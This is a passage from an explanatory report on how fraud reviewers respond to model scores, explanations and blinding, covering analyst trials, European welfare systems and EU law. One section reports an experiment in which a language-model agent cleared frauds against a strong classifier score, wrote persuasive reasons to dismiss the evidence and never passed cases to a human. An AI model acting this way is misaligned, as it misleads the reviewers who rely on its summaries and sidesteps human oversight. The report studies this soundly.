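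Two research teams have tested modern explanations on professional fraud analysts, using the same three analysts and the same large online merchant. Jesus and colleagues ran the earlier trial with 1,300 real payments from November 2019, each already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. All the payments came from the merchant's review band, where the model is least certain, and the researchers selected them so that half were fraudulent.

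The analysts first worked with the transaction data alone, then with the data and the score, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, a version of SHAP for decision trees, or TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method for such models. The explanations all had the same format, so the analysts could not tell the three methods apart by appearance.

| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
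|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |

With the score, analysts worked a quarter faster but were 11 percentage points less accurate, which left them barely better than chance. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which was significant at the study's threshold of 0.10. Adding explanations recovered about seven of the 11 points on average, but that gain was not statistically significant.

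All three analysts went through the stages in the same order and saw explanations only after judging payments in two earlier stages, so practice or boredom could account for part of any difference. Three analysts are also too few to show how fraud analysts in general would react, however many payments each one reviews.

### The second trial

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the trial under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, the true rate in the review queue. Analysts could also pass a payment to a senior colleague, as they normally would, instead of having to approve or decline it. They reviewed 500 payments with each display.

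The researchers added two placebo displays. One showed features picked at random from those the model used. The other showed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address or the second at which the payment arrived. If these displays had the same effect as SHAP or LIME, the effect could not come from the quality of the explanation.

They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, which they called percent dollar regret. It divides the revenue that wrong decisions lose by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in. For a payment of value *v*, they set these amounts:

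- Missing a fraud costs 3*v*, which covers the lost goods, the card company's fees and the risk of attracting more fraudsters.
- Declining an honest payment costs 0.8*v*. The customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase (0.5*v*) and a 10% chance of leaving for good, which would lose future purchases worth 3*v* (0.3*v*).
- Approving an honest payment brings in 4*v*, the purchase itself and the future ones.

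A missed fraud therefore costs almost four times as much as a wrongly declined payment of the same size. Under the decision rule from Agarwal and colleagues, an analyst who cannot pass the payment on should decline it when the probability of fraud exceeds about 21% (odds of 0.8 to 3). The threshold for refusing a claimant in the benefit example was 67%, so much weaker suspicion can justify declining an online purchase.

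The choice of measure matters a great deal in a queue where most payments are honest. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any display. But their regret would be about 13%, worse than the analysts' ever was, if fraudulent and honest payments were of similar value.

| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Passed to a senior analyst | Regret | Average time |
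|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds |
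| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds |

The score made analysts significantly faster and more accurate, but did not significantly reduce regret. With the score, they declined fewer legitimate payments but caught about the same share of frauds, and frauds cost the merchant the most. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy or regret. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per payment with SHAP than with the score alone, and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter.

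Amarasinghe and colleagues add ten minutes to the review time for each payment that an analyst passes to a senior colleague. If the averages in the table include this penalty, as the description of the measure implies, it accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved, and the analysts' own reviews became only about six seconds shorter. Without the penalty, SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME still added between 4 and 11 seconds to each review, so the explanations did take time to read.

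### Why the two trials disagree

The score lowered accuracy in the earlier trial and raised it in the later one. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the experimental design, especially the share of payments that were fraudulent. Analysts who expected the usual 15% fraud rate may have been too lenient when half the payments were fraudulent.

The score itself would have encouraged this leniency. Raising the share of fraud from 15% to 50% multiplies the odds of fraud by almost six but does not change the score on the screen. An analyst who had learned from daily work what a given score means, and applied that knowledge correctly, would have approved too many payments in the earlier trial. The researchers would have recorded this sensible use of the score as a loss of accuracy.

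Recalculating the earlier trial's accuracy for a queue with 15% fraud removes some of the disagreement, assuming that analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of honest payments. They would have been right about 77% of the time with data alone, 72% with the score, and 79% with explanations. The figure for data alone almost exactly matches the later trial. Accuracy with explanations is now slightly higher than with data alone, but it was lower in the original results.

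The share of fraud does not explain everything. Even after the recalculation, analysts with the score alone do worse than with data alone, and ten points worse than analysts with the score in the later trial. That part of the earlier result rests on only about 100 honest and 100 fraudulent payments, so chance could account for several points. The teams also changed the available decisions and the number of payments, and the analysts had seen these displays before the later trial, so nobody can say which change mattered.

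The two trials disagree less about explanations than they may seem to. Jesus and colleagues report that the gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that earlier work as finding a significant gain. Neither trial provides firm evidence that any of the three explanation methods helped analysts make better decisions.

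### Looking for anchoring in the merchant data

Neither team designed its trial to measure anchoring. That would have required showing different scores for the same payment, or recording an analyst's estimate before and after the score appeared. The analysts also knew in every stage that the payments came from the review band, so the trials cannot show how the flag alone affected them. Without a log of which parts of the screen the analysts read, nobody can tell whether the explanations narrowed their search.

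Analysts declined fewer payments when they saw a score or explanations, whereas one would expect them to decline more if these displays had fixed their attention on guilt. In the later trial, they declined 22.4% of payments with data alone, 17.0% with the score, and between 12.2% and 15.5% with the three kinds of explanation. The earlier trial's figures imply a similar fall, from about 26% with data alone to 22% with the score and 20% with explanations.

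This does not rule out anchoring, because an anchor can also pull a judgement down. The merchant's model gives scores from 0 to 1,000, and nearly all the payments in the review queue score between 500 and 617. An analyst who took a middling score as a sign that nothing was badly wrong would approve more payments. Because the range is so narrow, analysts can also learn little from the score about which payments in the queue are fraudulent.

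Jesus and colleagues had all three analysts review some of the same payments. Agreement between pairs of analysts fell from 77% with data alone to 63% with the score, but it should have risen if the score had pulled them all towards the same answer. Each figure comes from only about two dozen payments.

Analysts also declined fewer payments after the explanations appeared, which is harder to interpret. Amarasinghe and colleagues reported in the 2022 version of their paper that this drop was statistically significant for the explanations other than TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). They left this result out of the 2024 version, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, and concluded in both versions that explanations did not significantly change analysts' decisions. Analysts declined just as few payments when shown random features (13.3%)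 or irrelevant facts (12.6%), so the explanations' content probably did not cause the drop. Any extra panel may have had this effect, or the analysts may have become more lenient as the trial went on.

With the three genuine methods, analysts caught about 39% of frauds on average, compared with 49% with the score alone, and they declined about 10% of honest payments instead of 12%. The drop in frauds caught could be due to chance, because each display had only about 75 frauds. If it was real, the merchant would lose money. In a queue with 15% fraud, the two changes cancel out almost exactly in accuracy, but the missed frauds cost more than the extra sales bring in.

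Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the results with both placebo displays as very similar to the others, which is true of accuracy and regret. But with the placebo display that listed irrelevant facts, analysts caught only 29.9% of frauds, 19 percentage points fewer than with the score alone. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap this large in only one or two of every hundred comparisons. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because this was the largest of many possible gaps and the placebo displays came last. The gap is still the closest thing in either trial to a sign that a useless list can distract professionals from fraud.

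The contents of the genuine lists seem to have mattered little. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53% of the features they listed for the same payment, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME listed the same feature in almost nine out of ten explanations. But neither team found significant differences in accuracy between the methods. If analysts had relied heavily on the listed features, such different lists should have led to different decisions.

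The displays had a clearer effect on confidence. Analysts in the later trial said they were sure of their decision for 12% of payments with data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, this rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. They were less confident with the random and irrelevant lists, so they could tell sensible explanations from senseless ones, but they were about as accurate with either kind. If an agency asked its analysts whether the explanations helped, they would probably say yes.

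In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described different ways of using the explanations. One looked at them more closely if they consistently agreed with past experience. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read each explanation and checked it against the data, which may be why some reviews took longer. An average across so few people can hide the difference between an analyst who relied on the explanations and one who never looked at them.

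### Advice that fits what an official already thinks

An analyst who takes an explanation seriously only when it agrees with experience is protected against nonsense, but may also miss something the model detected and the analyst did not. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, found a similar habit among Dutch police officers. They gave officers recommendations from a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The recommendations either matched or contradicted the officers' intuitive professional judgement, and came with or without an explanation.

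Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust. The researchers conclude that officers do not follow such systems blindly and can correct faulty advice, but that a fair system will not correct an officer's own prejudices.

An officer who follows advice they agree with is not necessarily biased, since they would probably have made the same choice without it. It can also be reasonable to trust a source more when it agrees with one's own judgement, if that judgement is usually sound. The danger is that a benefit reviewer who already distrusts applicants with new bank accounts may then treat the flagged factor "new bank account" as independent confirmation, although the model has only used the same fact.

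In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) examined a more troubling form of this habit, which they call selective adherence: following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group the person being judged belongs to. In their three experiments in the Netherlands, people made decisions using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it.

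The first experiment, with 605 participants, found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. The second, with 904, confirmed this and also found selective adherence, meaning that people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed neither more deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence.

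The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test civil servants before the scandal, so officials may just differ from the public on this task. If the explanation is right, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

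The test for automation bias measured only whether people give an algorithm more credit than a human expert who makes the same prediction. It would show no difference if people over-relied on both equally. For a fraud agency, this means that replacing the model's flag with a referral from a colleague might not make reviewers any more critical.

Selective adherence is also a reason for an agency to look beyond overall error rates. Suppose a new list of flagged factors leaves the share of honest applicants who are wrongly refused unchanged at 10%. That average could combine a rate of 5% among the majority with 30% among a minority who make up a fifth of honest applicants. Reviewers would then be following the model's mistakes mainly where those mistakes fit their expectations. Neither merchant trial reported results by customer group, and the later one, with about 75 frauds per display, was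 too small to do so reliably.

### Case summaries written by language models

A reviewer given a list of flagged factors has to work out what they mean. A language model can instead write an account of the case that ends with a recommendation. Such a summary may save more time than a list, but it also determines which parts of the file the reviewer learns about first. If it leaves out the tenancy agreement in the benefit case, a reviewer who relies on it may never open the agreement.

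Sharma's experiment shows what kind of errors a reviewer might have to catch. A language-model agent investigated 60 simulated payments, half of them fraudulent, and made more mistakes than the fraud classifier it was meant to assist. The agent could look up the transaction details, the classifier's score and the five largest SHAP contributions to it, the accounts' links to other accounts, and the most similar known cases.

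The agent and the classifier disagreed on eight payments. In each case, the classifier's score pointed to fraud, but the agent cleared the payment because it looked more like a known honest transaction than a known fraudulent one. The agent was wrong about six of the eight, all of them missed frauds. With so few disagreements, chance could explain why the agent did worse.

In one of them, someone moved about 412,000 from one account to another that had started with a zero balance and had received transfers from nine senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 68%. The agent wrote that this score was the strongest evidence and that the nine senders could suggest a suspicious pattern. It then cleared the payment because the payment was closer to the nearest honest example than to the nearest fraudulent one. A reviewer reading this summary would see both the evidence of fraud and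 a confident reason to disregard it.

The agent could also pass a case to a human but never did. Sharma tried a rule that sends a case to a reviewer when the agent contradicts a clear score from the classifier. The rule picked out two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong on both. Sharma devised the rule after seeing the results, so an agency would have to test it on new cases before using it.

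Sharma did not test whether the summaries help analysts, and says that doing so would require an evaluation with fraud analysts or other intended users. The agent's accuracy does not show whether they help. A summary might save an analyst time by gathering the relevant facts even if its verdict is wrong, and a correct verdict might discourage the analyst from reading the file. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, a written justification from ChatGPT slightly improved accuracy, but participants could read the whole review in a few seconds, so the result is only a limited guide to how summaries would affect fraud analysts.

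Thibodeau, in *Fraud Risk Assessment*, summarises two experiments suggesting that auditors can learn better from a one-page story about a real fraud than from a traditional checklist. Such stories can help inexperienced auditors organise their knowledge more as experts do. But the story was about a different company, so it showed auditors what fraud can look like without telling them what to conclude about their client. A language model's summary is about the applicant whom the reviewer has to judge, and a persuasive story about that person could produce the tunnel vision that Findley and Scott describe in criminal cases.

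## What deployed fraud systems show their reviewers

Public agencies that use risk models differ widely in what they tell their staff. The table compares three welfare systems with one from child protection, where a software fault let researchers study how staff dealt with wrong scores in real work.

| System | What the reviewer knows about the selection | Risk score | Flagged factors | Random cases in the queue |
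|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit advances, Britain | Not that a model made it | Hidden | Hidden | Yes |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam, 2023 | That the model flagged the application | Yes-or-no label | The three most important | None reported |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands, until 2020 | That the file is high-risk | Known only to be high | Hidden | None reported |
| Child-abuse hotline, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | That the model scores incoming reports | Shown, from 1 to 20 | Hidden | Not applicable |

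### Hiding the model in Britain

DWP does not tell employees which requests for Universal Credit advances a model referred, or give them a risk rating. A list of flagged factors would reveal which requests the model referred, so employees presumably don't see one either. In the invented benefit case, the employee would find the new bank account, the old address and the late hour in the file, but nothing on the screen would highlight them.

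The employee can still infer that something selected the request, because DWP approves other requests automatically. Control cases make selection weaker evidence of fraud, but only if there are many of them. Suppose that 20% of flagged requests and 2% of control cases are fraudulent. If one request in ten is a control case, about 18% of the queue is fraudulent. If half are control cases, the figure is 11%. In either case, an employee who knew the mix would have good reason to be more suspicious of a request in the queue than of an ordinary one. DWP does not give the share of control cases in its record or its fairness assessment. A large share would take up a lot of staff time and may delay payments to many people nobody suspects.

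In its fairness assessment, DWP found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but that staff then refused both groups at the same rate. The model also referred some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, although staff refused them less often. DWP took these results as signs that the model worked less well for these groups, and decided to retrain it. Staff don't know the model's score, so they can't simply repeat it in their decisions, which makes DWP's conclusion more reliable. But if they can see an applicant's age and nationality in the file, their own prejudices could still distort the comparison.

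### What "3 times more effective" means

DWP reports that in 2024–25 the model was around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. DWP calculated this by comparing staff decisions on flagged requests with their decisions on a random sample. The ratio doesn't show what share of flags were right, because staff could have refused 9% of flagged requests and 3% of control cases, or 60% and 20%.

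The comparison is fairer because staff do not know which requests the model flagged. In the earlier invented table, reviewers without the display declined 70% of fraudulent requests and 10% of honest ones. At those rates, they would decline 22% of requests in the flagged group, where 20% are fraudulent, and about 11% in a random sample, where 2% are fraudulent. The model would therefore look about twice as effective as random selection.

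Suppose the reviewers can see which requests the model flagged, and the flag makes them decline 80% of the fraudulent ones and 20% of the honest ones, as they did with the display. They would decline 32% of flagged requests and still 11% of the random sample. The model would now look almost three times as effective, although it had selected the same requests.

The example also shows that the ratio can understate a model's ability to find fraud. Fraud is ten times as common among the flagged requests as in the random sample, but wrongful refusals in both groups bring the ratio down to two. Measuring the error in DWP's figure would require checking a sample of decisions against later evidence.

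DWP has not reported a trial of the blinding in either document. A trial would have to compare staff who see the score with staff who don't. The "3 times" figure is evidence about the model, not about whether hiding the score leads to better decisions.

In October 2026, a minister told Parliament that DWP does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The minister was probably distinguishing a formal investigation from a check before payment, which would make the answer consistent with the existence of the advances model. This distinction could also affect reviewers, since someone asked to check a request may be more open-minded than someone asked to investigate fraud.

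IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is also testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Staff have more choice about what to look for when they review a whole claim than when they check a single advance, so an early suspicion could do more harm in these reviews.

### Showing the reasons in Amsterdam

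Amsterdam took the opposite approach with Smart Check, a model that screened applications for welfare benefits in a 2023 pilot. The city wanted staff to see which data had led to a flag, according to *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms. Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up contributions from individual features, much like the additive model in the benefit example. Users can read these contributions directly from the model, without a separate method such as SHAP. Smart Check used 15 features. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), they included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file.

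In *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, a legal analysis of risk profiling, Çapkurt (2025) reports that staff handled a flag by working through a checklist of six questions. One was whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated something unlawful. Others concerned the applicant's income, assets and residence status. Çapkurt also refers to officials who received a risk score, but the accompanying flowchart shows that score as a yes or no, so staff may never have seen the underlying number.

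The risk score could have misled Amsterdam's employees. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, according to an independent analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the cases in its training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's manual process flagged only about 7% of people. If the model was well calibrated on its training data and 7% of applicants were in fact worth investigating, a score of 0.56 meant a probability of only about 9%. An employee who read it as 56% would have overestimated the risk by a factor of six.

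The city intended the checklist to prevent confirmation bias. Asking about the three data points forces an employee to judge whether they matter instead of accepting them. But it also means that employees consider the model's reasons in every review, while evidence in the applicant's favour may come up only if another question covers it.

Amsterdam also trained staff to avoid automation bias and divided the work among three people. One checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Applicants had more than one chance to be cleared, but the three judgements were not independent, because the second and third employees knew that a colleague had already found the application worth investigating.

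### What the Amsterdam pilot found

The model screened 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). The city had hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased instead, while the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation barely changed from the manual process.

Çapkurt, by contrast, reports that Smart Check selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports' finding deserves more weight because it comes from an independent analysis of the pilot's outcomes, although the city ran the calculations to protect applicants' data. The city's more favourable view may partly reflect an earlier internal test, in which the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Neither account is conclusive, because sources disagree on whether anyone screened the same applications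 by hand during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center describes a human review alongside the model's, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the manual process.

The pilot also revealed a new bias. An early version of the model had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals, so the city reweighted the training data. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, and it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city ended the project in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination.

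The pilot could not measure how the displayed reasons affected decisions, because no group of staff received the flags without the three data points. Its results therefore do not show that displaying reasons is a bad idea. Staff also helped determine which flags counted as correct, so the reasons could have inflated the model's apparent success.

The explainable model did help people outside the review process. The city and journalists could examine its features and test how it treated different groups.

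### High-risk files without reasons

The Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the childcare benefits system, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. One of the tools involved was a risk classification model that the benefits office used until 2020. It sent high-scoring applications to a special team for manual review.

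Citing a 2023 investigation by the consulting firm PwC, Çapkurt explains that officials on this team knew the applications were high-risk but not why the model had selected them. In interviews, officials told PwC that they had requested evidence as instructed and had possibly searched it extra carefully for the risk to confirm the high scores.

Çapkurt calls this undeniable evidence of confirmation bias in some cases, a stronger claim than the officials' own "possibly". The officials were also describing their work years later, and nobody had compared them with colleagues who did not know about the scores. Still, their description closely matches the definition of confirmation bias.

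Not knowing the reasons for a flag did not make the Dutch officials neutral, because they still knew that the model had flagged the file as suspicious. They lacked only the information that could have helped them test the suspicion. A well-designed blind review would have hidden the flag itself. In the benefit example, a call to the landlord could resolve the address mismatch, but a reviewer who knows only that the request is high-risk cannot tell that the call has explained the flag. After checking the address, they may look for something wrong with the bank account, the income or the identity papers.

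Officials who don't know what raised a risk score have a reason to ask for everything, which may help explain why the process was so demanding for parents. Parents had to supply annual statements, records of childcare hours and proof of payment, sometimes for several years. But the benefit rules were also very strict, so the lack of an explanation for the score may have played only a small part.

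Officials also used the scores outside the review team, to look for organised fraud and to select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. Of the 561 addresses that the benefits office proposed, it had chosen 56 solely because of the risk score. Hiding a score from one reviewer offers little protection if a colleague can start a separate investigation because of it. PwC could no longer establish how the scores had affected individual families, partly because of the state of the tax authority's records.

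### What other Dutch agencies tell their staff

The childcare scandal led Dutch agencies to re-examine their selection tools. In *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) sent 86 public service bodies a questionnaire about how they use these tools and received 36 complete answers. They asked the others only whether they used automated risk selection. Of the 50 that answered, 22% did, 68% did not, and 10% did not know. The researchers also held group discussions with 11 bodies, whose tools were mostly simple decision trees.

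Staff at only some of these bodies know the decision tree that selected a case. Some bodies withhold it on purpose so that staff can assess without prejudice whether a case is lawful. One hides both the score and whether the client was chosen at random. However, this body selects people for extra support, not for fraud checks, and an adviser who wrongly assumes that a client needs help can do harm but does not accuse them of anything.

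That body's approach also disadvantages clients, because an adviser who does not know how the tool produced a score cannot explain it to the client. The body describes its tool in a public register and in its privacy statement, but does not tell individual clients that an algorithm led to the offer of help.

A few bodies add random cases to their lists. One interviewee explained that without them, an accurate risk profile would show staff only people who had broken the rules, and staff might come to believe that most people break them. This concern is greatest when most flags are correct. If only 20% are, reviewers already see mostly honest people, and the random cases mainly make it harder to guess why a particular file is in the queue.

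Many of the agencies believed that selection did not influence how staff handled a file. They pointed to the steps between a flag and a decision. An inspector may read the file, visit the person at home and impose a fine only after finding a violation. But an early suspicion can influence the outcome at each step, as it can in a long fraud investigation. Drouen and colleagues did not observe staff at work, so their study shows only what agencies believe about how their reviewers behave.

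### Staff who overrode wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied how staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded to a model's scores when deciding which reports to investigate. The model used county records to score each report from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate the highest-scoring reports.

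A software fault caused the model to use wrong values for some inputs, so some of the scores on the screen were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared staff decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores.

Staff decisions changed after the county introduced the model, so the scores influenced them. But staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This counts against the view that people blindly follow the scores they see.

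The staff did not see the model's reasons, but they knew what the caller had alleged, which the model did not use, and they could look at county records themselves. This fits the laboratory finding that people correct an AI more easily when they can check its answer.

Fraud reviewers could probably catch similar faults, such as a model recording a ten-year-old bank account as two weeks old. They might find it harder to notice that a model had the correct age but gave it too much weight. The study mainly concerns faulty inputs, because it counted a score as wrong when it differed from the one the model should have produced. Even a correctly calculated score could have been a poor guide to whether a child was in danger. The study also had no group that saw the model's reasons, so it cannot show whether an explanation would have helped staff find more of the errors.

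### What counts as meaningful human review

European law complicates the choice between hiding and showing the reasons. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. National law can allow exceptions, but Dutch law has no general exception for decisions based on profiling.

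Human sign-off does not always avoid the GDPR's prohibition on significant decisions made solely by automated means. Banks almost always refused a loan when the German credit agency Schufa gave the applicant too low a score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the banks relied on it so heavily. A fraud agency whose reviewers decline nearly every flagged request could face the same objection.

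The Dutch data protection authority advised in October 2024 that agencies may use risk selection without a specific law if they meet five conditions. They must test for discrimination beforehand and keep checking for it afterwards. Legal consequences may follow only after "meaningful" human intervention. Selection must not automatically have other significant effects, and the people concerned must be able to find out about the selection.

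According to Drouen and colleagues' summary, the Dutch authority considers intervention meaningful only if the official can judge whether the selection was right in a particular case, and knows how the system works and how it influences the final decision. A DWP employee could not meet this standard, because they do not know that a model selected the request. DWP is not subject to the Dutch authority, but a Dutch agency that copied DWP's design would be.

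In May 2025, the Dutch member of parliament Van Nispen proposed nearly the opposite. His motion, *Motie van het lid Van Nispen* (Van Nispen, 2025), asked the government to use "blind" assessment wherever possible for all automated selection tools. The reviewer would not know what had triggered the selection and would presume the person innocent. The motion presents this as a way to guarantee meaningful human intervention and prevent tunnel vision. The authority also uses the phrase "meaningful human intervention", but it differs greatly from Van Nispen on what reviewers need to know.

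The motion's definition of blindness also allows reviewers to know that a file is high-risk, as long as they don't know what triggered its selection. The officials who reviewed childcare benefits were already blind in this sense. An agency could satisfy this part of the motion by removing the reasons from the screen and leaving a red warning label. The presumption of innocence is meant to prevent the prejudice such a label can cause, but telling reviewers to presume innocence is a weaker safeguard than removing the label.

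Çapkurt's interpretation of Article 22 is easier to reconcile with blind review. Under this interpretation, the main issue is how strongly the score influences what the official does, and the official does not have to know how the model works. A reviewer who never learns the score or that the model flagged the case cannot defer to either, so the computer is less likely to have made the decision in effect.

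Blinding the final reviewer solves only part of the problem, because being selected for a check can itself affect people. Çapkurt argues that if an agency investigates someone solely because of a model's output, the choice to investigate is probably an automated decision. In March 2024, the Dutch state's lawyers reached a similar conclusion about extra tax checks. In the benefit example, blind review might protect the applicant from an unfair refusal, but the applicant would still have had to undergo a check solely because of the model's output.

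An agency may be able to meet some of these demands by giving different people different information. One employee could decide the case without knowing about the model, while another checks whether the selection was justified and explains it to the applicant. Training could also teach staff how the model works in general without showing them why it flagged a particular case. Neither arrangement clearly satisfies the Dutch authority, which wants the person who intervenes to be able to judge the individual selection.

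### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. For automation bias, it requires only that they can remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, as the Canadian prosecution service concluded about tunnel vision.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that adversely affect them and rely on the output of a listed high-risk system. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This does not require the reviewer to see the flagged factors before deciding, but someone at the agency must be able to reconstruct the model's part in the process, so a blind design needs good records.

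These duties will not cover every fraud system. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. It also includes credit scoring but exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so a bank's payment analysts may work outside these rules. Many of the simple decision trees that Drouen and colleagues found may not count as AI, although the GDPR still applies to them.

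The EU has also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will therefore apply to benefit systems from December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because it depends on a system being classed as high-risk, it is unclear how much applicants can use it before December 2027.

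### The Dutch government's answer

In the Dutch government's response to the study by Drouen and colleagues, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (12 June 2026), the interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) wrote that meaningful human intervention always takes place between risk selection and a decision. The study does not support such a firm claim. Nearly all the bodies said that their staff assessed files themselves, but the researchers did not check this. One interviewee admitted that staff received no explanation of what the system had done, and that this fell just short of the data protection authority's standard.

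Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls human review an insufficient safeguard and recommends banning risk profiling in social security. A ban would remove the risk that a model's flag biases a reviewer. But agencies would still have to choose whom to check, and Amsterdam's manual process wrongly flagged women more often than men.

The Dutch government wants to keep using risk selection because it considers the practice essential for agencies with very large caseloads. In an annex to its response, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Ministerie van BZK agrees that more research is needed on how selection affects the way staff assess files and reach decisions. Parliament had adopted Van Nispen's motion asking for blind assessment wherever possible. The ministry reports that, as a result, the government's guidance on algorithms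 now recommends that agencies research how selection affects their staff's assessments.

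## Experiments on when the reviewer sees the model's output

An agency that follows the Dutch government's advice to research how selection affects its staff could start by varying when reviewers see the model's output. Reviewers could see the flag, the risk score and the flagged factors before they open the file, after they have recorded their own judgement, or not at all. Forensic laboratories already have procedures for this choice, and several experiments with AI advice have tested it.

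### Sequential unmasking

Senior FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a print connected with the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, attribute the mistake partly to the order in which the examiners worked. A database search had suggested Mayfield, and they compared the two prints side by side without first studying each one alone. An official review concluded that this probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which examiners read features of the suspect's print into the unclear one.

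In sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the crime-scene print and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The original 2008 version lets examiners change their notes afterwards as often as they like, provided they document each change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) object in *Context Management Toolbox* that documentation makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes. For example, a laboratory could cap the number of changes or let examiners add features but not delete any.

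Another option is to have examiners record how confident they are in each feature of a print before they see the suspect's. They can then revise tentative observations fairly freely. If they want to revise one they were sure of, the laboratory may require a review by a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's view, or it may forbid the change. If examiners have low confidence in many features, several of them could study the print independently and agree on its features before any of them sees the suspect's.

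In 2021, Dror and Kukucka extended the method to forensic work that doesn't involve comparing two samples. Their version orders information by its power to bias, its objectivity and its relevance to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5, where high ratings mean the examiner should see the information late or never. A colleague's opinion of the same print gets a 4 for biasing power and the worst rating for relevance, so a second examiner should not see it.

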